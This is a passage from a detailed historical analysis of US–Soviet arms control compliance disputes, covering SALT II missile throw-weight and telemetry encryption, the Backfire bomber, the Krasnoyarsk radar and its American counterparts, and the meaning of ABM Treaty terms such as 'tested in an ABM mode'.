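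A dispute over nuclear tests shows why such estimates call for caution. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Analysts had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from a distance and correct for differences in geology between the Soviet and American test sites. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department in 1987, recalls that the American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Reagan sided with those who thought it had. In 1988 the United States took measurements at the Soviet site, and in 1990 it withdrew the charge because its correction had been much too low. SALT II, by contrast, provided no way to check a missile's weight directly.

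### Why an old baseline helped Moscow

Comparing a new missile with an old one favoured the country that owned both. When the SS-13 first flew, no treaty limit depended on its throw-weight, so American analysts had little reason to determine it to within 5 percent, and they could not later collect better data from those flights. The Soviet Union had its own engineering records and could release the figures, keep them secret, or say that the Americans were wrong. To show a violation, the United States had to defend its own estimate, which the Soviet Union needed only to cast doubt on.

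The treaty defined other baselines better. Its text lists the agreed number of warheads for existing missiles: seven for the American Minuteman III, six for the SS-19, and ten for the SS-18. Neither government could later claim that an old missile had flown with more. The agreed data base covered the number of launchers and bombers in each category, but not missile weights.

The one permitted new type also had a proper baseline. Its features became fixed at its twenty-fifth launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Over the last twelve of those launches, no two measured values of the same feature could differ by more than 10 percent. The country testing the missile had to tell the other side when the series began and ended. The United States would therefore have known which SS-24 flights to watch and what to measure, whereas for the SS-13 it had only the data it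 had happened to collect.

The throw-weight of a submarine-launched missile was also at issue. SALT II barred such missiles from exceeding the throw-weight of the heaviest light ICBM. The 1985 White House directive mentioned a finding about "a Soviet SLBM" that was sent separately. Gertz's Washington Times article *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (1986) reported that a secret report listed the throw-weight of such a missile as a violation, and that his sources identified the missile as the SS-X-23.

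### Encryption that "impedes verification"

According to The Washington Post, a test missile typically transmitted telemetry on 40 to 60 channels, and the Soviet Union had been encoding some of them since the mid-1970s. An American official quoted in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* said that without the data on fuel flow, the United States would find it hard to determine the missile's range, throw-weight and launch-weight. The Soviet code was nearly impossible to break.

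For several years, American negotiators' instructions forbade them to use the word "telemetry", because it might reveal how much the United States could intercept. They argued instead for limits on "deliberate concealment" in general terms. Eventually a Soviet negotiator brought up telemetry himself. The United States did not propose a complete ban on encryption, mainly because its negotiators thought the Soviet Union would never accept one. Kaiser (1979), in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, reported less than three weeks before the signing that the Soviet Union was still encrypting its test signals.

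Under the resulting common understanding, each party was "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information", including encryption. But neither could engage in "deliberate denial" of the information whenever this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

To apply that rule, the Soviet Union had to judge which data the United States needed, without knowing exactly what American listening posts could receive or how analysts used it. The United States could not explain which channels it needed without exposing its intelligence methods, and it could not read an encrypted channel to find out whether the contents mattered. Edward Rowny, an American negotiator who decided he could not support the treaty, called the clause a "Catch 22" in his *Engineer Memoirs*. Earlier and later American officials were more diplomatic, but they conceded that deciding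 when encryption became excessive was a "judgment call".

The amount of encryption did not settle the question either. Humphrey cited reports that the Soviet Union had encrypted more than 70 percent of the telemetry from a submarine missile in January 1980, and called this a direct violation. But SALT II set no limit on the percentage of telemetry that could be encrypted. Encrypting 70 percent could be legal if the remaining channels carried everything needed to check compliance with the treaty. Encrypting the fuel flow channel could be illegal even if it made up only 5 percent of the telemetry.

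Soviet encryption rose sharply around 1981. Earle's "subjective view" was that Moscow increased it after the United States made clear that it would not ratify SALT II. By 1987 Washington was describing a far more extreme practice. Reagan complained of "extensive encryption" in his March *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, and the secret directive behind that report, *National Security Decision Directive 260*, described "almost total encryption". If that was accurate, the Soviet claim to be within the rules is hard to accept. The clause was ambiguous about moderate encryption, but SALT II limited the throw-weight of new missiles, and a country that encrypts nearly everything is almost certainly hiding some of the data needed to check that limit.

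The United States said that Soviet encryption, which officials described as most extensive on the SS-25, had impeded verification. It also said that it had convincing evidence of the SS-25's throw-weight. Both claims could be true, because encryption could make verification harder without preventing it, and the White House had needed nearly three years of tests to reach its finding. But a Soviet official could ask what essential data the United States had been missing, and the United States could not answer fully without revealing its methods. A ban on all encryption would have avoided this argument, because either side could detect an encrypted signal without understanding it.

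### When concealment was "deliberate"

The concealment clause had a similar defect. Article XV, paragraph 3, banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". An agreed statement defined these as measures "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". This repeated the word "deliberate" without saying how one government could establish another's intention.

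The arguments in the 1970s over the Soviet net and the American silo shelters had already exposed this problem. The weather may well have been the real reason for the shelters. But under a rule against deliberate concealment, a good enough reason could excuse a cover however much it hid.

SALT II banned silo shelters "which impede verification by national technical means", whatever the builders' intention. The parties could still argue about how much a particular shelter impeded verification, but they could both see the shelter and no longer had to establish why it was there.

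The general clause kept the word "deliberate", along with an exemption for "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The treaty did not list those practices, so a government could decide for itself which of its existing practices were exempt. A common understanding extended the clause to weapons tests, and specifically to measures that hid which launcher an ICBM belonged to. This made the clause easier to apply to this kind of concealment, which the White House accused the Soviet Union of during SS-25 tests.

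Humphrey made a weaker charge of the same kind in 1980. He cited reports that the Soviet Union had covered part of a huge new submarine with a tarpaulin, possibly to hide its missile launchers, and said that this "arguably" violated SALT II. The treaty's specific wording about missiles and launchers mentioned only ICBMs, so he would have had to rely on the general clause and show that the Soviet Union had put up the tarpaulin to prevent verification.

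### The Backfire bomber

The two governments disagreed about how to classify the Backfire, a Soviet bomber whose range was in dispute. SALT II named each side's existing heavy bombers, but not the Backfire. Instead, the Soviet Union assured the United States in June 1979 that it would not give the aircraft the ability to strike US territory, or increase its range for that purpose. The United States also held the Soviet Union to a limit of 30 new Backfires a year. Rowny considered leaving the Backfire out of the treaty's totals a major American concession.

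Soviet air force Backfires made temporary visits to Arctic bases in 1983, 1984 and 1985, which brought them closer to North America. The White House found this inconsistent with the Soviet assurance. But naval Backfires had used the same bases since 1975, and the Soviet Union could reply that using a different base does not give an aircraft a new capability. The production limit was easier to apply because it was a number. Reagan reported in 1987 that the Soviet Union had evidently built slightly more than the permitted 30 a year until 1984.

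### Violating an unratified treaty

SALT II never entered into force. A state that has signed a treaty still has a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before ratification, but Humphrey wrote that the Soviet Union had twice publicly disavowed this duty by 1980. The White House chose its terms carefully, accusing Moscow of violating a "legal obligation" under the ABM Treaty and a "political commitment" under SALT II.

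In 1982 Reagan decided that the United States would not "undercut" SALT II as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This commitment was vaguer than the treaty. A government could take it to mean respecting the main ceilings, or obeying every agreed statement, including the 5 percent tolerance. Washington held Moscow to the stricter meaning, but Earle's explanation of the rise in encryption suggests that Moscow may have followed a looser one.

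SALT II's ceilings also needed interpretation. Article III set a limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers "upon entry into force", but the treaty never entered into force. The United States therefore judged the Soviet Union against a cap of 2,504, which was the Soviet total when the treaty was signed but appeared in none of its articles, and found it in violation. The count also depended on old Bison bombers, some of which the Soviets said they had converted into refuelling tankers. The treaty required visible changes to 31 Bison tankers within six months of entry into force, so that deadline never began to run either.

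Even if both sides had ratified it, SALT II would have expired on December 31, 1985, eleven days after the White House directive. The United States announced that it would keep to the terms anyway, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported. Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, in *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter in a 1986 yearbook, described an administration "sharply divided" over compliance. The United States was also in the early stages of developing a second new missile of its own, the single-warhead Midgetman. Officials said this did not violate the treaty because paragraph 9 restricted flight tests and deployment, and the missile was far from its first flight.

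On May 27, 1986, Reagan ended the policy of observing both SALT agreements and gave Soviet noncompliance as his main reason. The United States exceeded the SALT II limits that November, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles. The Soviet Union kept the SS-25. When the two sides negotiated their next treaty on long-range weapons, they argued again about what made a missile a new type. According to *Engineer Memoirs*, the Soviet delegation resisted including throw-weight in the definition.

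## Was the Krasnoyarsk radar exempt as a space-tracking station?

Unlike the SS-25 dispute, which depended on weights that only the Soviet Union knew, the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was about something visible in satellite photographs. In July 1983, an American satellite detected the giant radar under construction in central Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The site was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The ABM Treaty required any new radar for early warning of a missile attack to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. The Soviet Union said this radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed from anywhere. It publicly maintained this until 1989, when it admitted the violation and promised to demolish the radar.

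### Why the treaty limited radars

A missile defence needs interceptor missiles, launchers, and radars that find incoming warheads and direct the interceptors toward them. The radars take longest to build, so a government that planned to defend its whole country in breach of the treaty would have to start on them years ahead, and its rival could see them being built. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1988), Colin Powell sent Reagan a paper reporting that experts from all the agencies involved agreed on this point and considered the limits on large radars essential to the treaty because of the warning time they gave.

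In Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side promised not to build a nationwide defence or provide "a base for such a defense". A large radar could become such a base, whatever its original purpose. The main concern was phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning the antenna and can switch quickly between many targets.

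In Article VI(b), each party promised that any early-warning radar it might "deploy in the future" would stand "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing out to sea can detect incoming warheads, but it loses track of them once they pass over it toward targets inland. A radar deep inside the country, facing across its territory, could track them for longer and help interceptors hit them.

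An agreed statement also barred the parties from deploying phased-array radars with a potential "exceeding three million", except for certain permitted uses. A radar's potential is its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. The three-million limit came from the smaller of two American missile-defence radars then under construction in North Dakota, whose potential the parties had agreed to count as three million.

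This was a low limit for a radar of the Krasnoyarsk type. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives the transmitting antenna of such radars as 30 by 40 metres. A radar with an antenna of that area, 1,200 square metres, reaches the limit at a mean power of 2,500 watts (3,000,000 ÷ 1,200), about what an electric kettle uses. The separate receiving antenna measured 80 by 80 metres, and the agreed statement did not specify which area to use when a radar had two antennas. Using the larger area would lower the permitted power to about 470 watts. The choice of area made no difference at Krasnoyarsk, because the Soviet Union defended the radar by its use, not its size.

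Above the limit, the agreed statement allowed phased-array radars for only five uses:

- as part of a permitted missile defence, inside its deployment area;
- at a missile-defence test range;
- for early warning, at the edge of the country and facing outward;
- "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space";
- as national technical means of verification.

A radar for tracking objects in space or for verification could stand anywhere and face in any direction.

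### One radar, several jobs

A single radar can do more than one of these jobs. Warheads from long-range missiles travel through space, so a radar that can detect them from far away can usually detect satellites as well. According to Podvig, the first Soviet early-warning radars were modified versions of radars for space surveillance and anti-satellite systems, and a 1972 plan called for future early-warning radars to also track objects in orbit. The American early-warning system Pave Paws tracked satellites too.

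The agreed statement offered no physical test of what a radar was for. It did not specify an antenna angle, a wavelength, or how much of its time a radar had to spend on satellites. Nor did it say whether space tracking had to be the radar's only purpose, its main purpose or just one of several. (The Standing Consultative Commission relied on purpose again in 1978, when it exempted early-warning and space-tracking radars from the term "tested in an ABM mode".)

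The United States had good reason to insist that a radar was exempt only if space tracking was its real purpose. Otherwise, either country could have built an early-warning radar anywhere and claimed the exemption because it also tracked satellites. Article VI(b) would then have restrained neither country, and a good-faith reading rules that out. But the United States then had to show what the Soviet Union intended to do with a radar that was still years from operation.

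### The Soviet explanation

The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983 and asked the Soviet Union to stop building it until the two sides had settled the question. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described the exchange from a secret American report. Starodubov said the radar would track the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft and help verify that both sides were meeting their obligations in outer space, so he was claiming the exemption for verification as well as the one for space tracking.

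Some Western experts took the explanation seriously. Gelb (1985), in *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*, reported that a preliminary British study called it "plausible". These experts said the radar's location and direction might suit satellite orbits that the Soviet Union planned to use. They also doubted the more alarming American theory that the radar was for "battle management" (directing interceptors to incoming warheads), because it had no interceptors nearby and no protection against attack. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported a similar judgement from the CIA. Administration officials answered that the Soviet Union could add protection later and that the radar could pass its data to other radars closer to the interceptors.

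The Soviets also had a technical answer to the argument that the antenna pointed too low for a space tracker. A phased array steers its beam electronically, so the beam can point in a different direction from the one the building faces. The Americans were working from photographs of an unfinished building, so they could not rule out that the finished radar would aim higher.

In 1987 Moscow went further. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* (1987), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, described an informal Soviet proposal that had appeared in the Danish press. The Soviet Union would limit the radar's electric power and allow periodic inspections, so that the United States could be sure the radar could only track satellites. This would have replaced the dispute over the radar's purpose with a limit that inspectors could measure. The United States did not respond. By then it wanted the radar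 demolished, and under a power limit the building would have remained standing, so the Soviet Union could have used it differently later.

### What the location and design showed

*National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions Reagan approved for the 1988 review of the treaty, sets out the American evidence most fully (reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). The radar faced northeast across Soviet territory, toward a border 4,600 kilometres away, and closed a major gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. It resembled other phased-array radars that the Soviet Union had described as early-warning radars. Its antenna performed best toward the horizon, where an early-warning radar has to look.

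The radar's location and direction did not fit the space-tracking explanation well. It faced northeast, and Tyuratam and Plesetsk, the launch sites that Starodubov had mentioned, lie far to the west, behind it. American analysts concluded that it could not observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, or the first orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California. They conceded that it might track some satellites in medium and high orbits, but said that it could do so only rarely and that other Soviet radars were better at it.

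This was strong evidence that the Soviet Union had not chosen the site for space tracking, but weaker evidence that the radar was meant for battle management. About twenty senators, including Bob Dole, made that allegation in a letter that Powell forwarded to Reagan. They argued that the radar was very powerful, stood near important missile fields, and was so far inland that it gave up at least six minutes of warning. Senior officials had told Gelb that the total warning time for a submarine-launched missile was only about 22 minutes, so the loss was more than a quarter. But other administration analysts thought Moscow had accepted the loss because it could not maintain two earlier stations on the northern tundra and could supply an inland one from the Trans-Siberian railway.

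The radar's wavelength was also evidence against a battle-management role. The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Podvig gives a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres for radars of the Krasnoyarsk family. With an 80-metre receiving antenna, the beam is about 19 to 25 kilometres across at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. For the radar that guides Moscow's missile defence, he gives a wavelength of about a centimetre and a receiving antenna 16 metres across, so its beam is about 0.6 kilometres across at the same distance. A radar can locate an object more precisely than its beam width, but the Krasnoyarsk design was still much less suited to guiding an interceptor than the Moscow radar.

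The Soviet radar built specifically for space surveillance also used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres, so wavelength could not distinguish early warning from space tracking. The evidence against the space-tracking claim was the direction the Krasnoyarsk antenna faced and the fact that a space tracker would have had nothing useful to do there.

The United States rejected a Soviet proposal to sort radars into types by their technical characteristics. Its 1988 instructions stated that comparing physical features seen from outside "will provide only ambiguous conclusions" about which radars were for missile defence and which were for early warning. The United States preferred to judge each radar together with the systems around it. This made sense as intelligence analysis, but it meant that neither government could work out in advance exactly which radars the other would accept.

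### Was an unfinished radar "deployed"?

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists spend about four hours at the site. They took roughly 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), the visitors found shoddy construction, no protection against a nuclear blast, and at least two years of work left. They doubted that the radar could ever serve in a missile defence. Their Soviet hosts told them that the radar was only for tracking satellites.

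The visitors concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". Article VI(b) prohibited deploying a radar, and they reasoned that one without working equipment was not yet deployed. The Los Angeles Times opinion article replied that the treaty expressly counted facilities under construction. But that provision, in Article II, applies to the components of a missile-defence system, and the State Department had said in 1972 that these did not include early-warning radars. The treaty therefore did not specify when deployment of an early-warning radar begins.

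The article's better argument relied on the American definition of "deploy", which was to site something at a particular place. That definition also fits the reason for the rule, because if a radar became illegal only when it was switched on, the other side would lose the years of warning that made radars worth limiting. The visit therefore weakened the charge that the radar was for battle management much more than the charge that the Soviet Union was building an early-warning radar in a forbidden place.

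### How Moscow gave up the defence

On December 24, 1986, nine months before the visit, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev had already written in an internal note that the construction at Krasnoyarsk contradicted Article VI(b), because the antenna faced into the country when the treaty required it to face out. He added that Soviet representatives had given the Americans many explanations about monitoring space, which the Americans disputed. Other Soviets admitted privately that the radar was an embarrassment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*.

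By 1988 the Soviet Union said it had stopped work on the radar and hinted that it would take it down as part of a new treaty on long-range weapons. American officials debated whether to call the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough under international law to let the United States suspend some or all of the ABM Treaty. According to Powell's paper, most legal and policy experts thought the radar met the definition. Some of them still opposed saying so, partly because no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and an accusation without a response might look weak.

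Reagan instructed the delegation to the 1988 review not to make the accusation yet, but to warn that the United States would have to consider it if Moscow did nothing. The delegation was also to say that no new agreement on long-range weapons was possible while the radar stood, and to insist that the Soviet Union demolish both buildings and blow up their foundations. According to Podvig's history, the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and pledged to demolish the radar. Podvig also writes that the Soviet government had approved it in September 1979 as one of a new series of early-warning radars.

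The rule about location was clear, and the radar broke it. Katayev needed only to compare the antenna's direction with the text to see this. But the treaty's wording gave the Soviet Union a defence that was hard to disprove conclusively, because the exemption for space-tracking radars depended on the builder's purpose and the radar could have tracked some satellites.

### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union also complained about American radars. Its most serious complaints concerned Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in northern England, which had had early-warning radars since before 1972. The United States replaced the one at Thule with a large phased-array radar and planned to do the same at Fylingdales. Neither site is on the edge of American territory, so Article VI(b) would have banned both radars as new deployments. Their legality depended on whether replacing an old radar counted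 as deploying one "in the future".

In instructions printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, American officials answered that the treaty protected the two sites, not merely the equipment there in 1972. Neither side had proposed limits on modernizing existing early-warning radars, and the treaty contained none. American officials also argued that the rule was meant to keep large radars out of each country's interior while preserving early warning, which both sides considered good for stability. They accused Moscow of inconsistency because it had claimed the right to modernize its own early-warning network with phased-array radars.

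The treaty text supports the Soviet objection more than this answer suggests. Article VII expressly allows each party to modernize and replace missile-defence systems, but no article says the same about early-warning radars, though the negotiators evidently knew how to write such a permission. The State Department assured the president in 1972 that existing early-warning radars "would not be affected", but it also said that Article VI would prohibit new ones in third countries. A new phased-array radar on an old site could fall under either statement. Fylingdales was harder to defend if, as the Los Angeles Times opinion article claimed, the new radar was to stand near the old one rather than in the same place. The article called Thule "almost surely" a violation.

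That verdict seems too confident, but so does the American claim that the two cases had nothing in common with Krasnoyarsk. The phrase "deploy in the future" is ambiguous. It can mean putting a radar at a new site or putting up a new radar at any site, and only the second reading forbids replacing an existing radar. Krasnoyarsk had no earlier radar to replace, so the Soviet Union could not use the American argument there.

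Moscow repeatedly tried to link Krasnoyarsk to the American radars. It offered to accept those radars if Washington accepted Krasnoyarsk, and later offered to stop building Krasnoyarsk if work stopped at Fylingdales. The United States refused to make such a trade because it considered its own radars legal and Krasnoyarsk illegal.

American officials also dismissed Soviet worries about what the new radars might eventually do, saying that they could not substitute for missile-defence radars. In January 2000, however, the United States gave Russia a draft protocol for a limited national missile defence that, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*, would have let existing early-warning radars perform missile-defence functions. The draft shows that the Soviet concern about the radars' potential was reasonable, although it does not prove that they could perform those functions in 1988, and the United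 States acknowledged that its plan required changing the treaty.

### Pave Paws and Shemya

The objections to Pave Paws were weaker. These radars stood near the edges of the United States and watched mainly for missiles launched from submarines. Each had a 240-degree field of view. On a straight coast only 180 degrees face the sea, so such a radar would also cover 60 degrees of the country behind it. If the Soviet side asked whether this made "oriented outward" meaningless, the American delegation had instructions to reply that the wide view reduced the number of radars needed and that the treaty did not mention coverage.

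The reply was correct about the text. Article VI(b) regulated a radar's location and orientation, but not the width of the arc it covered. A limit in degrees would have fixed this omission, and the other side could have estimated the angle from photographs of the antenna. But even on a strict reading, a coastal radar that mostly covers the sea is much closer to complying with the rule than one 700 kilometres inland that faces across the country.

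In 1975, the Soviet Union also questioned a large phased-array radar on Shemya, an island near the western end of Alaska's Aleutian chain. The United States said that the radar would serve verification, space tracking and early warning. The same mixture of uses was disputed in Siberia, but Shemya is at the edge of American territory. The radar could therefore be legal there whichever purpose was primary, and the United States did not have to prove its intentions.

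### The radar at Vardø

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia accused the United States of abusing the same exemption. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reported the complaint when the treaty was 28 years old. The complaint concerned Globus II, an American-built radar at Vardø, Norway, about 60 kilometres from the Russian border. American and Norwegian officials said the radar tracked debris in orbit. The Russian Defence Ministry said it spied on Russian missile tests and would become part of an American missile defence. One Russian general found this especially outrageous after the American campaign against the Krasnoyarsk radar.

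Theodore Postol, a missile-defence radar specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that a site nearer the equator would make more sense for tracking debris. He thought the radar in Norway violated "the spirit" of the treaty. The Norwegian defence minister called it a debris monitor but declined to discuss its secret intelligence tasks.

The treaty allowed large phased-array radars as national technical means of verification, and observing the other side's missile tests is one way to verify an arms agreement, so proof that Globus II watched Russian tests would not have established a violation. Russia would have had to show that the radar was part of a missile defence or that it was for early warning, since Article VI(b) did not allow the United States to deploy early-warning radars in Norway. Postol proposed that the United States and Norway either tear Globus II down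 or promise to switch it off during Russian tests. Russia could have checked that promise without knowing what the radar was for, because receivers across the border can detect a working radar's signal.

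## What did "tested in an ABM mode" and "other physical principles" mean?

Two other phrases in the ABM Treaty caused disputes. In 1975 the United States questioned whether the Soviet Union had tested air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", which the treaty forbade but did not define. Ten years later, the United States itself wanted more freedom to test defences based on "other physical principles" in space, so the Reagan administration adopted a permissive reading of a statement about them.

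### What counted as a missile-defence test

The treaty did not limit defences against aircraft, but the same kinds of radar and interceptor might one day stop missiles. Article VI(a) therefore forbade each side to give air-defence equipment "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test it "in an ABM mode". Under Article II, which defined the components of a missile defence, a radar of a type tested in an ABM mode counted as an ABM radar, so the treaty limited where its owner could put it.

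The American delegation gave its own interpretation on April 7, 1972, seven weeks before the signing. According to the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, the United States would consider equipment tested in an ABM mode if, for example:

- a launcher fired an ABM interceptor;
- a missile flew against a target on the path of a strategic missile, flew as part of an ABM test at the same range, or climbed higher than air defence required;
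- a radar took measurements on such a target during re-entry, or as part of an ABM test at the same range.

The American delegation exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation, meaning those that protect a test range or record what happens there. This was sensible, since both countries needed radars to follow their own missile tests. But a radar that tracks a falling warhead for its designers does much the same thing as a radar in an early test of a missile defence. The official collection lists the American interpretation among the unilateral statements and records no Soviet reply.

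### The SA-5 radar

The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. In 1973, American intelligence detected a new signal during Soviet ballistic missile tests that resembled the signal of the SA-5's radar. In April 1974 analysts linked it to the flight and re-entry of the missiles, and by early 1975 they were reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar was tracking them. These dates come from a Defense Department paper attached to Connor's White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (1976).

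The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in February 1975. At the next session, that spring, the Soviet side denied that it had tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode. It added that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for instrumentation, and indicated that it was using the SA-5 radar for this purpose. The Soviet delegation had said the same about instrumentation in May 1972, and the American interpretation contained a similar exemption.

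By then the activity had stopped, and the United States did not detect it in any missile test after February 1975. In late April the American commissioner said he assumed both sides now agreed that such use of an operational air-defence radar would be inconsistent with Article VI. He added that he was willing to close the matter. The Soviet side replied that the issue was settled. The Defense Department paper does not record whether the Soviet side accepted the American assumption.

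The paper also did not settle what the radar had been doing. It might have been recording test flights, helping to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, or collecting data for a new system. A State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in 1979 noted that an upgrade would have required much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the SA-5, neither of which had followed. That makes an upgrade unlikely. The sudden end to the tracking is harder to interpret. The Soviet Union could have stopped to satisfy the United States, or because it already had the data it wanted.

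Graybeal ranked the SA-5 first among the eight issues the United States had raised. He also thought the negotiators had been right not to define "tested in an ABM mode" with numerical limits, because the other side could have designed its tests around them, while general language gave each government more room to challenge suspicious conduct. The SA-5 case partly supports him. The United States could object early, without showing that the radar had crossed a particular limit, and the conduct stopped. But the Soviet Union never had to admit that the conduct was forbidden, and the United States had to keep watching in case it resumed.

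### Kamchatka and the "current test ranges"

The meaning of "test ranges", another undefined term, came into question over a radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, in the Soviet Far East. Article IV exempted missile-defence components from the deployment limits if they were used for development or testing and located within "current or additionally agreed test ranges". The treaty did not list the ranges, and the Soviet delegation had never confirmed the American list, which named Sary Shagan as the only Soviet range.

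In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on Kamchatka, in the area where its test ICBMs landed. The United States identified it as an ABM radar. The radar was illegal unless Kamchatka was a current test range, because the Soviet Union already had its one permitted missile defence around Moscow. But an older ABM radar was already there, so Kamchatka had arguably been a test range when the treaty was signed.

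The American commissioner raised the question on December 8. Eleven days later, the Soviet side replied that a range with instrumentation radars had existed on Kamchatka in 1972 and that it was prepared to treat this as a current range. The United States did not consider the new radar strategically significant. It mainly wanted the Soviet Union to acknowledge that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were its only ranges for missile-defence tests, and the Soviet Union did so. A sentence in 1972 could have prevented the dispute if the Soviet delegation had been willing to complete the American list.

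### The definition of 1978

The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with both problems in its *Agreed Statement* of November 1, 1978. The statement named two current ranges for each country, including Kamchatka, and set a procedure for adding more. In 1972 the United States had maintained that neither side could use a new range without prior agreement between the governments. Under the 1978 text, a country only had to notify the other within 30 days of starting certain construction work and answer any questions, after which the range would count as "additionally agreed".

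The statement then defined "tested in an ABM mode" by what each component did:

- An interceptor counted if it tried to intercept a strategic missile under the guidance of an ABM radar, whether or not it succeeded, or if an ABM launcher fired it and an ABM radar guided it.
- A launcher counted if it had fired an ABM interceptor.
- A radar counted if it had guided an ABM interceptor, or had tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding one.

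This definition was more precise than the American interpretation of 1972, but it was partly circular, because a radar could become an ABM radar if it was tested in an ABM mode, and such a test involved an ABM interceptor or another ABM radar. Read literally, the list did not cover an air-defence missile that attacked a ballistic missile using only its own air-defence radar. The separate ban on giving such equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles still applied, and the statement referred to it.

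A radar no longer counted as "tested in an ABM mode" just because it had tracked a missile during re-entry, the conduct at issue in the SA-5 case. Instead, the two sides promised in a separate paragraph not to use air-defence radars as instrumentation to "make measurements on strategic ballistic missiles" at test ranges. This promise applied whatever the purpose of the measurements, so the Soviets could no longer rely on their defence of 1975.

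Other parts of the statement still depended on purpose. The term did not apply to radars built and used only as instrumentation, or to a radar that happened to have a missile pass through its field of view while doing its normal work. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) records the understanding that such a passage did not count as tracking. It also records that the two sides could put phased-array instrumentation radars with a potential above three million only at the test ranges, while smaller ones that measured strategic missiles could also be placed where test missiles landed.

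The commission later tightened one of these rules. In 1978 the parties had promised not to test air-defence and missile-defence components at the same range at the same time. But air-defence radars could also operate there to protect the range, and an outside observer might not be able to tell whether a radar was doing that or being tested. In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), each side agreed not to launch strategic missiles toward a range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air-defence components there were operating. The only exception was if a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared unexpectedly, and a country that used this exception had to explain the circumstances within 30 days.

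The governments kept the 1978 definition secret. It was still classified in April 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000). The public could therefore judge alleged violations only by the American interpretation of 1972, which was stricter in some respects.

### Defences that did not exist yet

The negotiators also had to decide what to do about future technologies, such as lasers that might replace interceptor missiles. An American negotiator later explained in a paper published by the State Department that they could not define components whose technology they did not yet understand. The United States tried instead to ban anything capable of substituting for an interceptor, launcher or radar. "In that, we failed," the negotiator wrote, and Agreed Statement D was the compromise.

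Statement D concerned missile defences "based on other physical principles" that either country might create. If such systems appeared, the parties would discuss "specific limitations" on them in the Standing Consultative Commission and agree on those limitations through the treaty's amendment procedure. The stated aim was to prevent both sides from deploying missile defences except as Article III allowed.

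Article V of the treaty banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space, or mobile ones on land. Whether Article V applied to new technology became important after 1983, when Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, including weapons and sensors in space. On October 6, 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted developing and testing systems based on new physical concepts (Harbour, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*).

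The two readings had these consequences for a missile defence based on a new technology:

| Activity | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing a fixed, land-based system | allowed at agreed test ranges | allowed |
| Developing and testing a system in space, in the air, at sea or on a mobile launcher | banned | allowed |
| Deploying any such system | banned unless the parties amended the treaty | banned unless the parties amended the treaty |

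### The argument over the text

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad reading. Article II described a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer took this list to define the systems that the rest of the treaty regulated, so in his view Article V banned space-based interceptors and radars of the 1972 kind but not a space-based laser. He held that only Statement D dealt with newer systems, and that it restricted their deployment but not their testing. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (May 1987) added that Statement D would have been superfluous if Article II already covered future technologies.

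Supporters of the traditional reading answered that Article II defined a missile defence by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles". They took the word "currently" to introduce the components that such systems had in 1972 and to imply that those components might change. On this reading, Article V banned space-based lasers as well as space-based interceptors.

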